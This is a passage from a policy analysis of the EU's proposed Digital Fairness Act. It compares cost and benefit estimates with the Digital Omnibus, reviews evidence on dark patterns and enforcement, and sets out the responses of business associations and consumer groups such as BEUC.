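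If the Commission calculated its totals for the preferred option, they include the benefits and costs of a ban that it then left out. Both the €13.7 billion and the €678 million would therefore be somewhat too high for the text that Parliament and Council are now considering. The size of the overestimate depends on how much harm such advertising causes, which is hard to measure with surveys because people rarely notice when an advertisement targeted them for being lonely or in debt.

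### Comparing the estimates with the Digital Omnibus

The Commission expects the Digital Omnibus to save companies about €5 billion by 2029. This figure is not directly comparable with the estimates for the DFA, because the two measure different things. Governments have an interest in such comparisons, and in April 2026 the presidency of the Council of the EU compiled the costs and benefits of various EU laws from the Commission's impact assessments in an annex to the Council's *Economic consequences of EU legislation* (2026).

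| | Consumer package: benefit | DFA: cost | Digital Omnibus: saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Up to €13.7 billion a year | €678 million a year | About €5 billion by 2029, or €1.2 billion a year |
| Who gains or pays | Consumers gain | Companies pay | Mainly companies gain |
| What it counts | Losses avoided, including time | Cost to business; breakdown unclear | Administrative costs |
| Period | Each year once the rules have their full effect | Each year | Running total |
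| Main uncertainty | How far behaviour would change | What companies would have to redesign | Which changes Parliament and Council accept |

The consumer package is worth more than eleven times as much a year as the omnibus, €13.7 billion against €1.2 billion. The ratio is nearly three if the omnibus figure used is €5 billion, but that appears to be a total for about four years, since four times €1.2 billion is €4.8 billion.

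The same estimates can make either programme look larger, depending on the period counted. If the legislators agreed quickly and the DFA took effect in January 2029, consumers would have had one year of benefits by the end of 2029, worth at most €13.7 billion. If it took effect in 2030, they would have had none by then. Delay could also reduce the omnibus savings, because the data half of the omnibus is still under negotiation. If none of the savings began until 2028, companies would have saved €2.4 billion by the end of 2029, half the expected amount.

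Subtracting one figure from the other would not give a meaningful balance in any case, because the gains and losses fall on different people and organisations. A consumer's gain from avoiding a subscription trap does not compensate a hospital for the cost of keeping records, nor does a company's saving from filing fewer reports repay a teenager who has overspent in a game. Deciding which matters more is a political judgement.

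A comparison limited to companies comes closer to the industry's complaint. The omnibus would save companies €1.2 billion a year, and the DFA would cost them €678 million, more than half of that saving, leaving €522 million. The DFA's cost to companies would be only about 3% of the €22.3 billion a year that the Commission expects its simplification measures as a whole to save.

Even this subtraction is rough. The omnibus figure covers administrative costs, whereas the DFA figure probably includes the cost of redesigning services, which the Commission's simplification target excludes. The omnibus and the DFA also often affect different companies. An AI developer that never sells to consumers could benefit from the omnibus without paying anything for the DFA, while a mobile game studio might pay a great deal and save little. The Council has also already changed the omnibus, so the savings may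 differ from the Commission's 2025 estimate.

The comparison could change most if consumers' time were counted in both programmes, since the Commission counts it only for the consumer package. If each of the EU's 450 million consumers spends one minute a week on cookie banners, and an hour is worth €10, the banners cost them about €3.9 billion a year, more than three times what the omnibus is supposed to save companies. On those assumptions, the browser signal that the Council deleted could have been the most valuable simplification in the package, even if it had removed only half of the banners.

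## Measurements of online practices and of enforcement

The main alternative to the Digital Fairness Act (DFA) is better enforcement of existing consumer law. In November 2024, two years before the proposal, three retailers' associations called for more effective enforcement "instead of new regulation" in a press release, EuroCommerce's *Study on Digital Fairness* (2024).

Whether they are right depends partly on how common unfair designs are, how many are already illegal and how often authorities stop them. The best-known figures cover only how common the designs are.

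### How common dark patterns are

The *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment*, which Lupiáñez-Villanueva and colleagues wrote for the Commission in 2022, is the source of the most quoted figure: 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers had at least one dark pattern. The researchers made test purchases and checked sites from eight EU countries and Norway against a list of some twenty designs, such as false countdowns and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) repeated the figure the day before the proposal, in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026).

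National consumer authorities arrived at a much lower figure the same year. In a sweep, in which authorities check many traders at once for the same problems, they found dark patterns on about 40% of 399 online shops. They also found them in 27 of 102 shopping apps. Kühling and Sauerborn (2024) report these numbers in *Digital Fairness in Online Retail*, a legal study for the retail associations.

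The thesis *Dark patterns in Austrian eCommerce* (Limbeck, 2023) reported a still lower figure, finding at least one dark pattern at around 16% of Austria's 250 largest online retailers. Limbeck wrote a program that searched shop websites for phrases typical of dark patterns. Such a program cannot check whether "only two left" is true, and it will miss a cancel button in pale grey, so the 16% could include some honest shops and leave out many dishonest ones.

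Much of the gap between 97% and 40% may reflect how many designs each study looked for. The sweep looked for only three, which each appeared in about 14% of shops on average. If every shop had a 14% chance of using any given design, independently of the others, about 36% of shops would have at least one of three designs, and 93% would have at least one of eighteen, the number of types that the Commission's study charted for online shopping. Real shops don't choose designs independently, and some designs are much rarer than others, but the example shows that both figures could describe much the same market.

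Neither figure measures how serious the designs were. A site counts towards the 97% whether it tricks people into a subscription or only tells departing customers that it is "very sad" to see them go.

All three counts also date from 2022 and 2023. The ban on deceptive interfaces in the Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to most platforms only since February 2024, so the counts cannot show whether it works. Finding out would require checking the same sites again with the same list.

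### What the Fitness Check found

The Commission's Fitness Check, published in October 2024, evaluated the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the Consumer Rights Directive (CRD) and the directive on unfair contract terms for the period 2017 to 2023. A supporting study surveyed 10,000 consumers, according to a companion report, the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)258* (2024). That report also used the authorities' sweeps.

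The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Fitness Check* (2024) rates the directives on five criteria. They did best on EU added value, meaning that they achieved more than member states could have separately. They did worst on effectiveness, which the Commission called "limited" because complaints and harm remained high. It found the directives' aims as valid as ever and wanted to keep their mix of general principles and specific bans.

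The evaluation put consumers' losses from problems online at €7.9 billion a year, or about €18 per person, with the highest losses among younger people. The Commission calls this estimate conservative. Surveys of this kind tend to miss some harm because people can't report problems they haven't noticed, such as well-made dark patterns. But they can also include complaints about traders who did nothing illegal.

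Complying with the three directives cost businesses between €511 million and €737 million a year. Only 10% to 18% of traders, depending on the task, reported high compliance costs, and most reported low costs or none. The €7.9 billion is harm that occurred even with the directives in force, so it is not a measure of their benefit to set against these costs. Their benefit is the harm they prevented, which is much harder to observe.

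The Commission blamed both weak enforcement and unclear rules for the limited effectiveness. It found too few court rulings on how the directives apply online, partly because bringing a test case carried considerable risk and a difficult burden of proof. It also found that the broadly worded provisions were "not specific enough" for digital interfaces and that traders could not turn general principles into design decisions. According to the full report, as quoted by Freshfields, the UCPD's blacklist covers only "a limited number of dark patterns" and applying it "hinges upon a case-by-case assessment".

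Each side can therefore quote the half that supports its position. At the start of the DFA proposal, the European Commission summarises the problems as "gaps and legal uncertainties", without mentioning weak enforcement. The retailers stress enforcement. The evaluation did not try to measure how much of the harm each cause accounted for, and it warned that its evidence made it hard to attribute any effects to the directives.

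### The retailers' study

Ecommerce Europe, EuroCommerce and Independent Retail Europe commissioned *Digital Fairness in Online Retail* (2024), fearing that new rules would burden their members because of other industries' practices. Jürgen Kühling, a law professor in Regensburg, and Cornelius Sauerborn, a lawyer in Munich, wrote it. They took their definition of dark patterns from their earlier opinion for the German online retailers' association bevh, *Rechtliche Rahmenbedingungen sogenannter „dark patterns“* (2022). Kühling then built on the 2024 findings in a journal article, *Dark Patterns undermining Digital Fairness*, so the three texts are best treated as one assessment.

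For their 2024 study, Kühling and Sauerborn used only examples that others had collected, mainly from the sweep and from the 29 shopping sites in the Commission's study, and examined which existing rules cover them. They concluded that the law already largely addresses these practices and needs only minor adjustments.

Some of their objections to the Commission's study are convincing. A countdown is deceptive only if nothing changes when it reaches zero, and they found that the researchers had documented this for just one site. They also question an example of "hidden costs" in which a shop charged €9.90 for collecting a €3.40 product. The fee was high, but the customer could see it before paying.

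These objections are hard to reconcile with the study's main conclusion, however. The study cites the prevalence of dark patterns in the same sources as a sign of weak enforcement, but if many of the examples were not really dark patterns, they are little evidence of whether authorities enforce the law. The sweep is better evidence of weak enforcement than the Commission's study, because the authorities were looking for countdowns that were actually fake. But they did not name the shops, so outsiders cannot check their judgements, and the figures give a tiny shop the same weight as a market leader.

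The sweep's three designs show what the legal argument looks like in practice:

| Design | Shops, out of 399 | Existing rules, according to Kühling and Sauerborn |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 70 (18%) | Information duties; rules on misleading and aggressive practices; data protection law |
| False hierarchy, which visually favours one option | 54 (14%) | Duties to explain rankings; the UCPD's general clause if those are not enough |
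| Fake countdown | 42 (11%) | Partly the UCPD's blacklist; otherwise its rules on misleading actions |

The answers are less certain for other designs. According to the study, existing law "may" prohibit trick questions, and virtual currencies that obscure prices are "likely" to be illegal under the rules on price indications. An authority that has to win in court might hesitate to act on such answers, and this is the uncertainty that the Fitness Check described.

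The associations' funding influenced the study's choice of subject, but it does not make the legal reasoning wrong, and readers can check that reasoning against the statutes. The study deals with dark patterns in retail, so it cannot settle whether existing law is adequate for endless scrolling on a video app or for a game that sells progress to children.

Kühling and Sauerborn are also more open to new rules than the associations' summary suggests. The press release reports that shifting the burden of proof to traders would undermine their fundamental rights. Kühling and Sauerborn reject a general shift, but they consider it "conceivable" to make traders keep records when they claim that stock is low or that other people are looking at an offer, because customers cannot check these claims. They also recommend adding practices to the blacklist case by case. The DFA would add ten designs,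 so their recommendation supports the Commission's method here, though not necessarily every entry.

### Why the same fact supports both sides

Suppose that a tenth of shops use a fake countdown, although the law prohibits it. A retailer can argue that the rule is fine and the authorities should enforce it, since dishonest shops would ignore a second ban too. A consumer group can argue that shops ignore the rule because it is too vague to apply quickly, and that a clearer ban would change this. The practice would persist under either explanation, so counting more countdowns cannot show which is right.

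The German government's Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs (SVRV) makes the second argument most directly. It writes in *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that enforcement "can only be as good as the rules to be enforced". Its example of an unclear rule is the DSA's ban on deceptive interfaces, and it cites a February 2025 judgment of the Bamberg Higher Regional Court on which cases the ban covers. The council also warns that the DFA should not merely add another layer to existing law.

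The retailers' own study supports part of this, stating in its final paragraph that "the more unclear the rules are, the more difficult it is to enforce them". A more precise ban would therefore help enforcement. For example, if an official needs 200 hours to prove that a design is likely to distort consumers' decisions, but 20 hours to prove that a shop used a blacklisted design, the same team could handle ten times as many cases.

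Two pieces of evidence help a little to separate the explanations. The first is the sweep itself. Fake countdowns, which the blacklist already partly covers, appeared in 11% of shops, compared with 14% and 18% for the two designs that depend more on general rules. This fits the view that clear bans work better, but the difference is modest, and nobody knows how common each design would have been without any ban. Blacklisting a design clearly doesn't make it disappear, since some shops were still using fake countdowns.

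Euroconsumers' *CPC Network Position Paper* (2026), from a group of consumer organisations, describes wide gaps between active and passive national authorities, even though all of them apply the same EU directives. If unclear rules were the whole problem, the authorities would struggle about equally, so some of the difference must come from money, staff or political will. Comparing the prevalence of dark patterns in each country with its authority's budget and number of cases would test this much better than another EU-wide percentage.

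"Enforce first" is also a stronger argument against some parts of the DFA than others. It applies well to false claims about stock, which are already illegal, but not to the off switch for autoplay or the confirmation at the end of a free trial, which authorities cannot enforce because current law does not require them.

### The proposal to strengthen enforcement

Most sides agree that cross-border enforcement needs to improve. Under the current Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Regulation, the Commission helps coordinate national authorities' actions but cannot enforce the rules itself, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). If an authority is slow or short of staff, the Commission cannot take over its case.

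Cases often end with commitments from the trader rather than a penalty. In *Modernising Consumer Protection Enforcement in the EU* (2025), BEUC accepts that commitments can resolve problems but warns that traders may use the negotiations to delay. It also doubts that fines are enough for powerful traders, which often accept them as a cost of doing business.

BEUC, BusinessEurope and EuroCommerce disagree about much of the DFA, but in May 2025 they jointly called for a revision of the CPC Regulation. A year later, BEUC and the European Consumer Centres, which advise people on cross-border purchases, repeated the call in *Now is the time to strengthen cooperation* (2026). Euroconsumers asked for direct enforcement powers for the Commission, while EuroCommerce, in its *Recommendations for the revision of the CPC Regulation* (2026), supported a stronger mandate only for "certain EU-wide infringements".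 After the proposal was published, the retail associations repeated in a statement on EUbusiness that the Commission's powers must be "clearly defined and proportionate".

Under its proposals, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in the cross-border cases it handles itself. In coordinated national cases, the maximum fine would remain at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million where turnover figures are unavailable, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

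The turnover used to calculate the maximum fine affects it more than the two-percentage-point difference in rates. For a company with €5 billion in worldwide sales, including €600 million in the countries concerned, the Commission could impose a fine of up to €300 million. National law would have to set the maximum fine at €24 million or more.

A high maximum fine deters a company only if the company sees a high enough chance of being caught. If a subscription trap earns the same company €20 million a year and the chance of a €300 million fine is 5% a year, the expected fine is €15 million and the trap is still profitable. At 10%, the expected fine rises to €30 million, which is more than the trap earns. The proposal's effect will therefore depend on how many cases the Commission takes on, and each case will need investigators who understand interfaces and data as well as law.

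Central enforcement would also not cover shops that sell mainly in one country. For them, "enforce first" means funding national authorities better, which governments could do now without new EU law.

Kühling and Sauerborn point out that EU consumer law already applies to companies from outside the EU when they target European consumers, but that there may be an enforcement gap. The Commission wants to require these companies to appoint a legal representative in the EU who would cooperate with authorities, which would give investigators someone to contact. Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in Europe could still be difficult.

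This may be why some want stronger measures. EuroCommerce asked for a way to temporarily suspend a trader's access to the EU market. At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, where the Chinese shopping platform Temu also appeared, a senior Commission official said regulators should be able to suspend platforms as well as fine them (Newman, 2026, *EU regulators seek more powers to enforce consumer protection laws*).

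### Why the Commission needs a regulation to enforce

Because the UCPD is a directive, a shop that misleads customers breaks national law, such as French law for a shop in Lyon. To fine a company for the same practice across the EU, the Commission would have to apply up to 27 national laws or hold the company to a text that does not bind it directly. A regulation binds companies directly across the EU, which is why the Commission calls it a "legal precondition" for central enforcement.

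The two proposals also depend on each other. The new CPC Regulation would set out how the Commission investigates, while Article 30(4) of the DFA would bring unfair practices within the Commission's investigative powers and Article 35 would set the fines. If Parliament and Council passed only the CPC Regulation, the Commission could not use the new procedure against most misleading or aggressive selling. If they passed only the DFA, national authorities would have to enforce it alone.

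Even if both passed, the Commission could not enforce the CRD or the directive on unfair contract terms against companies, because they would remain directives. On the Commission's reasoning, it could act against an app for making cancellation deliberately complicated, but not for refusing the 14-day right of withdrawal. Most of the laws that the CPC proposal would amend, such as those on the rights of air, rail and bus passengers, are already regulations, so they do not raise this problem.

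This dependence weakens the retailers' position, since they cannot easily welcome central enforcement of the rules on unfair practices while rejecting any regulation on them. But central enforcement depends more on the form of the law than on its content. Parliament and Council could follow "enforce first" most strictly by turning the UCPD into a regulation word for word and leaving out the new chapter on digital fairness, which would still give the Commission rules to enforce.

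But for designs outside the existing blacklist, the Commission would have to prove how each one is likely to affect consumers' decisions, and it would have to do so against the companies best able to pay for a long court case.

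## How business has responded

Business associations began objecting to the Digital Fairness Act (DFA) well before the Commission published a text. Their statements are good evidence of what companies want and which costs they expect, but much weaker evidence of what compliance would cost, because most include no figures and an association that opposes a law has reason to predict the worst.

### The joint letter of March 2026

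On 16 March 2026, eight months before the proposal, 34 European and international associations wrote to Commissioners Virkkunen and McGrath. The European Tech Alliance, which represents European technology companies, initiated the letter, according to the newsletter *A Growing Stakeholder Divide on the DFA*. DIGITALEUROPE, a digital industry federation, published it, and the direct-marketing federation FEDMA was among the signatories. *New EU consumer law's scope and ambition splits industry and advocacy groups* (Brandstätter, 2026) had reported three days earlier on the letter and on a rival letter from consumer and digital-rights groups.

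The associations asked the Commission to "pause and reset" the DFA. They wanted it to improve enforcement first by revising the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Regulation, and to clarify how the EU's digital laws fit together. They also called it "premature" to consider a DFA before the end of the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's separate review of those laws. Many of them had probably taken this position long before, as a EuroISPA statement from June 2025, also on behalf of several associations, had already suggested better enforcement as an alternative to new rules.

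The signatories quoted the Council's conclusions of 26 February 2026 to show that governments shared their concern. In those conclusions, ministers asked for new initiatives to match the "overarching objective of simplification". The European Commission cites the same document in its proposal, but for its sentence about "existing regulatory gaps". Because the ministers asked for both simplification and action on those gaps, the conclusions support neither a pause nor the Commission's particular proposal.

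The November proposal met few of the requests:

| Request in March | What the Commission did in November | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the DFA | Proposed it in the quarter it had planned | No |
| Revise the CPC Regulation first | Proposed both on the same day | Partly |
| Wait for the Digital Fitness Check | Relied on the 2024 evaluation of consumer law | Apparently not |
| No prescriptive design rules | Included an off switch for addictive features, though adults would have to use it themselves | No |
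| No longer blacklist | Added ten designs and a power to add more | No |
| No duties modelled on the Digital Services Act (DSA) for all online businesses | Extended DSA bans on deceptive design and some advertising to other traders | No |
| Clarify how the digital laws fit together | Exempted platforms from advertising rules that the DSA already imposes, but left other overlaps unclear | Partly |

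The second request was hard to meet because central fines for unfair practices depend on a regulation like the DFA, so the Commission could not have introduced them through the CPC Regulation alone. But it could have started with faster coordination between national authorities. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise had asked it in *Call for Evidence* (2025) to begin the CPC review immediately, to protect consumers without a DFA.

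*A Growing Stakeholder Divide on the DFA* reports that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted at least 96 meetings on the DFA between top Commission officials and lobbyists from December 2024 to early February 2026. About 83% of them involved industry. The Commission did choose a milder rule on addictive design and a narrower one on advertising than it had considered, but outsiders cannot tell how much the meetings influenced these choices.

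### Technology, games and advertising companies

CCIA Europe, whose members include large American technology companies, responded on the day of the proposal. It made legal points about duplication and vulnerable consumers, and its head of policy, Alexandre Roure, warned of a "legislative bidding war" in which Parliament and Council would keep adding restrictions. The warning has some basis, since the two institutions added the "nudification" ban to an omnibus meant to relax the AI Act, but they could also shorten the DFA.

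CCIA Europe accepts two parts of the package. Peters writes that an EU-wide regulation "might help reduce divergence" between countries, and the association supports closer cross-border cooperation through the CPC revision.

A year before the proposal, DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital fairness* (2025) blamed the plan on a "mistaken belief" that technology companies need special regulation. It argued that consumer law rests on principles that adapt to new practices without constant revision. But the Fitness Check had found such principles too vague for digital interfaces, and DIGITALEUROPE's argument holds only if a company can tell in advance what a principle requires of its checkout page. In a reply that also defends its proposals for the Digital Omnibus, the federation has said that it supports "robust consumer protection" in general.

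DIGITALEUROPE (2025) was warmer about that package, calling it "an important signal". It also published a survey in which only 8% of its member companies felt positive about Europe's trajectory, down from 30% two years earlier. The members' estimated compliance costs had risen by 12%. The survey predates the DFA by a year, so it reflects unhappiness with existing rules and cannot show what the DFA would add.

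European technology companies make much the same case as their American competitors. In May 2026 the European Tech Alliance complained that overlapping duties under the GDPR, the DSA, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act were making compliance harder for European companies, according to Digital Watch's *European Tech Alliance urges EU to simplify digital rules*. The Digital Markets Act is a weak example because it binds only a handful of very large "gatekeeper" companies, most of them American. The other three laws can easily all apply to a single European shopping or music app.

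At a Brussels conference in March 2026, Snapchat and TikTok said the DFA should apply only where the DSA leaves a real gap. Eugene McQuaid of TikTok added that companies already following rules for their sector should get credit for that under the DFA. The Commission has done roughly this for personalised advertising, but not clearly for addictive design.

Tencent, the Chinese games company, argued at the same conference against broad restrictions on loot boxes. It pointed out that buying them is optional and that they help to finance free-to-play games. The Commission would ban them only for minors, so adults could still fund the games by buying them. Whether that would be enough depends on how much of the revenue comes from minors, and Tencent's argument would be easier to assess with a figure. A high figure would show that the ban was expensive, but it would also be awkward for the company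 because it would show that the business relied on selling loot boxes to minors.

By November, advertisers had less to object to than they had feared in March. FEDMA's *Industry Calls for a Reset of the DFA to Ensure Simplification* (2026) warned of legal uncertainty and duplicated requirements. The proposal adds no new restrictions on most targeted advertising to adults, so marketing agencies would mainly have to comply with the influencer rules and the narrow bans in Article 12.

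### Retailers

On 12 November, three retail associations, EuroCommerce, Ecommerce Europe and Independent Retail Europe, jointly complained that the Commission was talking about games, influencers and social media while "a significant part" of the proposal would burden shops. That description is fair, since about half of the proposal's fourteen main duties and bans could apply to an ordinary online shop, including those on deceptive interfaces, customer service and the use of influencers. But several of these restrict things that few shops do, such as setting prices by profiling vulnerable customers.

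The associations also made two specific complaints about prices. One concerns a rule the Commission left unchanged, Article 6a of the Price Indication Directive. Since May 2022, a shop that announces a price reduction has had to state the lowest price it charged in at least the previous 30 days. Suppose a shop normally sells a coffee machine for €100, cuts the price to €80 for one weekend in early November, and then offers it for €75 on Black Friday. It must present the Black Friday offer as a reduction from €80, or about 6%, although most customers that month saw a price of €100.

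The rule is meant to stop shops from briefly raising a price so that they can advertise a cut. The retailers say it fragments the single market and discourages genuine offers. It does fragment the market, since each government may set different rules for perishable food, products new to the market and reductions that increase in steps. A chain planning one sale in ten countries has to check the rules in each. Making the exceptions uniform would reduce that work with little harm to consumers, but shortening the 30-day period would bring back some of the false discounts.

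Their other complaint is that the DFA takes a "highly restrictive approach" to price comparisons, which they say would harm widespread and legitimate business models. These comparisons include those with a competitor's price or the manufacturer's recommended price. Outlet stores and discounters depend on them, and may be the businesses the associations have in mind. The seriousness of the problem depends on which comparisons the rule covers. Buyers would lose nothing if shops had to stop comparing their prices with recommended prices that nobody charges, but they would lose useful information if a shop could not tell them it is cheaper than a nearby competitor.

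Alexis Waravka of Independent Retail Europe predicted that the proposal would "mostly add disproportionate compliance costs on trustworthy retailers". In the same statement, the associations said they would carefully assess what the proposals meant for retailers. They had had one day to read the package and could hardly have calculated the costs, so the prediction is best read as a first impression from people who know the trade.

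The associations were more positive about the CPC revision. Shops in Europe compete with sellers outside the EU that ignore its rules, and the associations think a stronger Commission could help in the largest cases.

### Small firms and general employers

SMEunited, which represents crafts and small businesses, titled its press release "heavy compliance burden, very light simplification for SMEs". Its president, Davide Galli, said a craftsperson with a web shop "cannot be expected to navigate several overlapping regimes".

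Fixed costs make this a reasonable worry. If a legal check of a website costs €2,000, that is 1% of annual sales for a shop that sells €200,000 a year, and 0.001% for one that sells €200 million. Large companies have more screens to check, but rarely a thousand times as many.

Galli also said that small firms "are not the source of manipulative online practices". There is not enough evidence to confirm this, because national authorities did not name the shops where their sweep found dark patterns. A three-person business can also copy a fake countdown from a template as easily as a large one can. It is more plausible that small firms suffer from such practices, since an honest shop loses customers to a rival that fakes scarcity.

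SMEunited declared "careful optimism" about enforcement. It supports quicker joint action by national authorities, more similar penalties across the EU and measures against non-EU sellers. It describes the Commission's stronger role as coordinating and sharing good practice, which is much less than the power to investigate and fine that the Commission has proposed for itself.

The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, which represents employers of all sizes, warned that the DFA "is not just a regulation for Big Tech" and would affect any business that sells to consumers online. In *Digital Fairness Act Risks Adding Unnecessary Red Tape*, it accepts, as CCIA Europe does, that a regulation may reduce the legal uncertainty caused by different national versions of the rules. In May 2025, BusinessEurope, the federation to which it belongs, had joined consumer groups in calling for the CPC revision.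 Business therefore largely got the proposal it had requested on stronger cross-border enforcement, though not in the sequence it wanted.

### More rules

Galli's statement combines three complaints with different remedies. If the EU should add no rules, Parliament and the Council should reject the digital fairness chapter. If the rules cover the wrong firms, they should narrow the rules. If the reliefs are too small, they could keep the new duties unchanged and cut more elsewhere.

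The proposal adds nearly twenty obligations and contains a handful of reliefs. The Commission doesn't deny that it adds rules, but says they are necessary. Martins Prieditis, a deputy head of unit in its justice department, told the March conference that better enforcement alone was unlikely to fix the current framework when so many traders might be using questionable designs.

Prieditis also said the DFA would focus on design and make rights easier to use, rather than add disclosure duties. The off switch and the confirmation after a free trial fit that description. But the Commission also proposed disclosure duties: labels for influencers' posts, real-money prices for game currencies and a price display in ticket queues.

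Some of the best evidence for the industry's view comes from the Commission's cases. In February 2026 it told TikTok in preliminary findings under the DSA that endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations might breach the platform's duty to limit risks to users. Eleven days later it opened proceedings against the shopping platform Shein, partly over points and rewards that may be addictive. The Commission therefore believes that existing law can reach addictive design on very large platforms. However, the TikTok findings are not a final decision, and these DSA duties do not apply to a mid-sized game or a language app.

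### The wrong firms

Companies disagree about which firms the new rules should target. Reuters' *EU broadcasters say Digital Fairness Act should target Big Tech, not them* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Europe's biggest broadcasters and media groups told the Commission to target Big Tech instead of media companies, which are already heavily regulated. They feared for their business models and for media pluralism. The Creative and Media Business Alliance (CMBA), an informal coalition that includes the press, music and publishing, added in June that its members' services "differ materially" from the ones that had caused concern. CMBA (2026) nevertheless supported strong safeguards for minors. SMEunited wants new duties only for the platforms and business models "where the risks lie". DIGITALEUROPE objects to special rules for technology companies.

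The Commission cannot satisfy every business group. Limiting the DFA to large platforms would please broadcasters and craftspeople, but it would create the special regime that DIGITALEUROPE opposes. It would also leave small fraudulent web shops outside the new ban on deceptive interfaces.

The text supports the claim that the DFA would apply far beyond Big Tech. The DFA would give publishers some duties, such as the advertising bans in Article 12, that social networks already have under the DSA. This would make the two groups' duties more equal, but the added work would fall on publishers.

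The Commission answers complaints that the act would cover the wrong firms by saying that all traders should "play by the same rules", in EUbusiness's summary. It also says that stronger enforcement would protect honest businesses from unfair competition. The existing directive on unfair practices has covered every type of trader, including broadcasters and corner shops, since 2005. People who cannot cancel a newspaper subscription lose money just as people who cannot cancel a dating app do, however valuable the journalism is.

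Much of the proposal, including the rules on game currencies, streaks, trials and tickets, already applies only to businesses that use or offer these things, which is close to what SMEunited asked for. The group's complaint applies most strongly to the general duties, such as giving customers the right to reach a human in customer service.

### Small reliefs

The third complaint is the most justified. Galli called the simplification measures "quite insignificant among the new requirements", and a domestic shop that sells physical goods would get almost nothing from them. Isabelle Pérignon, the Commission's director for consumers, had raised higher hopes at the March conference, where she named simplification among her three priorities and called the DFA a "unique opportunity" to see which rules the EU could abolish, improve or clarify.

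When the Commission announced the DFA in its 2030 Consumer Agenda, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (2025) welcomed the aim of simplifying consumer law but found "few specific proposals" for doing it.

Industry tends to find any relief too small, which is one reason for caution. An association negotiating for its members has little to gain from saying it is satisfied. In March 2026 the German industry federation BDI judged the Commission's wider digital simplification "not bold enough" in *Digital Fitness Check* (2026), although the Digital Omnibus would save companies far more paperwork than the consumer package. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) found that industry complained the whole programme was too slow, while digital-rights groups complained it went too far.

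The Commission replies that it ruled out relief measures that would weaken consumer protection, and that a single EU-wide text is itself a simplification. CCIA Europe and the Swedish employers partly agree about the single text.

But the same point strengthens the retailers' complaint about price reductions. Article 6a is part of a directive, and governments have used its options differently, so a chain with shops in several countries faces the same kind of fragmentation that the Commission wants to end for unfair practices. The simplification directive leaves out the price rules, but Parliament and Council could ask to include them. Making the national exceptions uniform would help even a retailer that gets nothing else from the package.

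## How consumer groups, digital-rights groups, scholars and legislators have responded

Business groups tend to present the Digital Fairness Act (DFA) as conflicting with the Commission's simplification agenda. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations, supports the DFA and opposes much of the Digital Omnibus, which it regards as deregulation.

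### What BEUC asked for and what it got

BEUC welcomed the DFA on 10 November 2026, the day before the Commission published it. Its director general, Agustín Reyna, said that where websites exploit people's vulnerabilities, legislators "must introduce clear redlines". Given the timing, the statement supports the plan in general rather than individual articles. BEUC does not consider the DFA a duplicate of existing law. It argues that newer laws such as the Digital Services Act (DSA) cover only specific parts of the digital world, while the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) is a "safety net" for every sector and needed an overhaul.

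BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a March checklist that condenses a December 2025 position paper of the same name, sets out its detailed demands. BEUC came close to getting what it wanted on subscriptions. It had asked for an easy cancellation button, and the Commission would require one for every online subscription, Stanciuc (2026) reports in The Next Web. Contracts could still renew automatically, but according to Renew Europe (2026), the liberal group in the European Parliament, traders would have to send a reminder before each renewal with the date and the cost of continuing.

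On most other subjects BEUC got part of what it asked for:

| BEUC's request | The Commission's proposal | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A general ban on dark patterns and a longer blacklist | Both | Yes |
| Addictive features off by default | An off switch | No |
| No paid virtual currencies | Real-money prices; currencies off by default for minors | Partly |
| No paid loot boxes or pay-to-win | Banned for minors; anyone can see the odds and disable loot boxes | Partly |
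| No personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities | Limits on some profiling-based advertising and prices | Partly |
| No profiling-based prices, except discounts | Banned only where they are likely to harm minors or vulnerable consumers | Partly |
| Joint liability for influencers, agencies and brands | Brands and agencies share responsibility | Largely |

The Commission repeatedly chose to ban practices for minors and give adults a choice, where BEUC wanted a ban for everyone. BEUC's version would often be the simpler law. A game company that may not sell loot boxes to anyone does not have to find out who is under 18, publish odds or build a setting that lets adults choose. However, it would lose more revenue than under the Commission's approach.

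BEUC may also have got part of what it wanted on price comparisons, since retailers object that the DFA's rule is too restrictive. BEUC had asked the EU to allow comparisons only with the lowest price of the past 30 days. Read literally, that would ban even truthful comparisons with a competitor's price.

Two other requests would have changed consumer law more deeply. BEUC wanted "fairness by design and by default" to become part of the professional diligence that the law expects of every trader. It also wanted traders to prove that they comply once a consumer points to possible misconduct. To do so, a company would need to record why it designed each screen as it did. The second request is the hardest item on the checklist to reconcile with a programme for cutting paperwork, but it would help consumers, who cannot see a company's internal tests.

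### BEUC's idea of simplification

Reyna reacted much more harshly to the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. In BEUC's *EU's plan to simplify digital laws to benefit mainly large companies*, he called it "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". The German consumer federation vzbv drew the same distinction in the slogan "Simplification Yes – Deregulation No" and asked for clear rules that keep the existing level of protection.

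BEUC's *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* (2026) makes ten recommendations, two of which support changes that the Commission proposed. One is the single portal for reporting data breaches and similar incidents, as long as companies do not end up reporting less. The other is the browser signal that would have replaced most cookie banners. Most of the rest ask legislators to reject or narrow a change.

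The Commission has proposed a definition of scientific research that would include work that also supports innovation. Under the proposal, researchers could reuse personal data that people had handed over for another purpose, and would not have to inform them if doing so took too much effort. BEUC fears that an AI developer could label its product development as research and reuse customers' data on that basis. Whether it could do so depends on how courts read the definition, which also requires the work to add to society's general knowledge and meet ethical standards. BEUC finds these conditions too vague to keep commercial projects out.

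BEUC also objected to the procedure. The Commission had not prepared a dedicated impact assessment, although it later prepared one for the DFA, and outsiders had no chance to comment on central changes such as the new definition of personal data.

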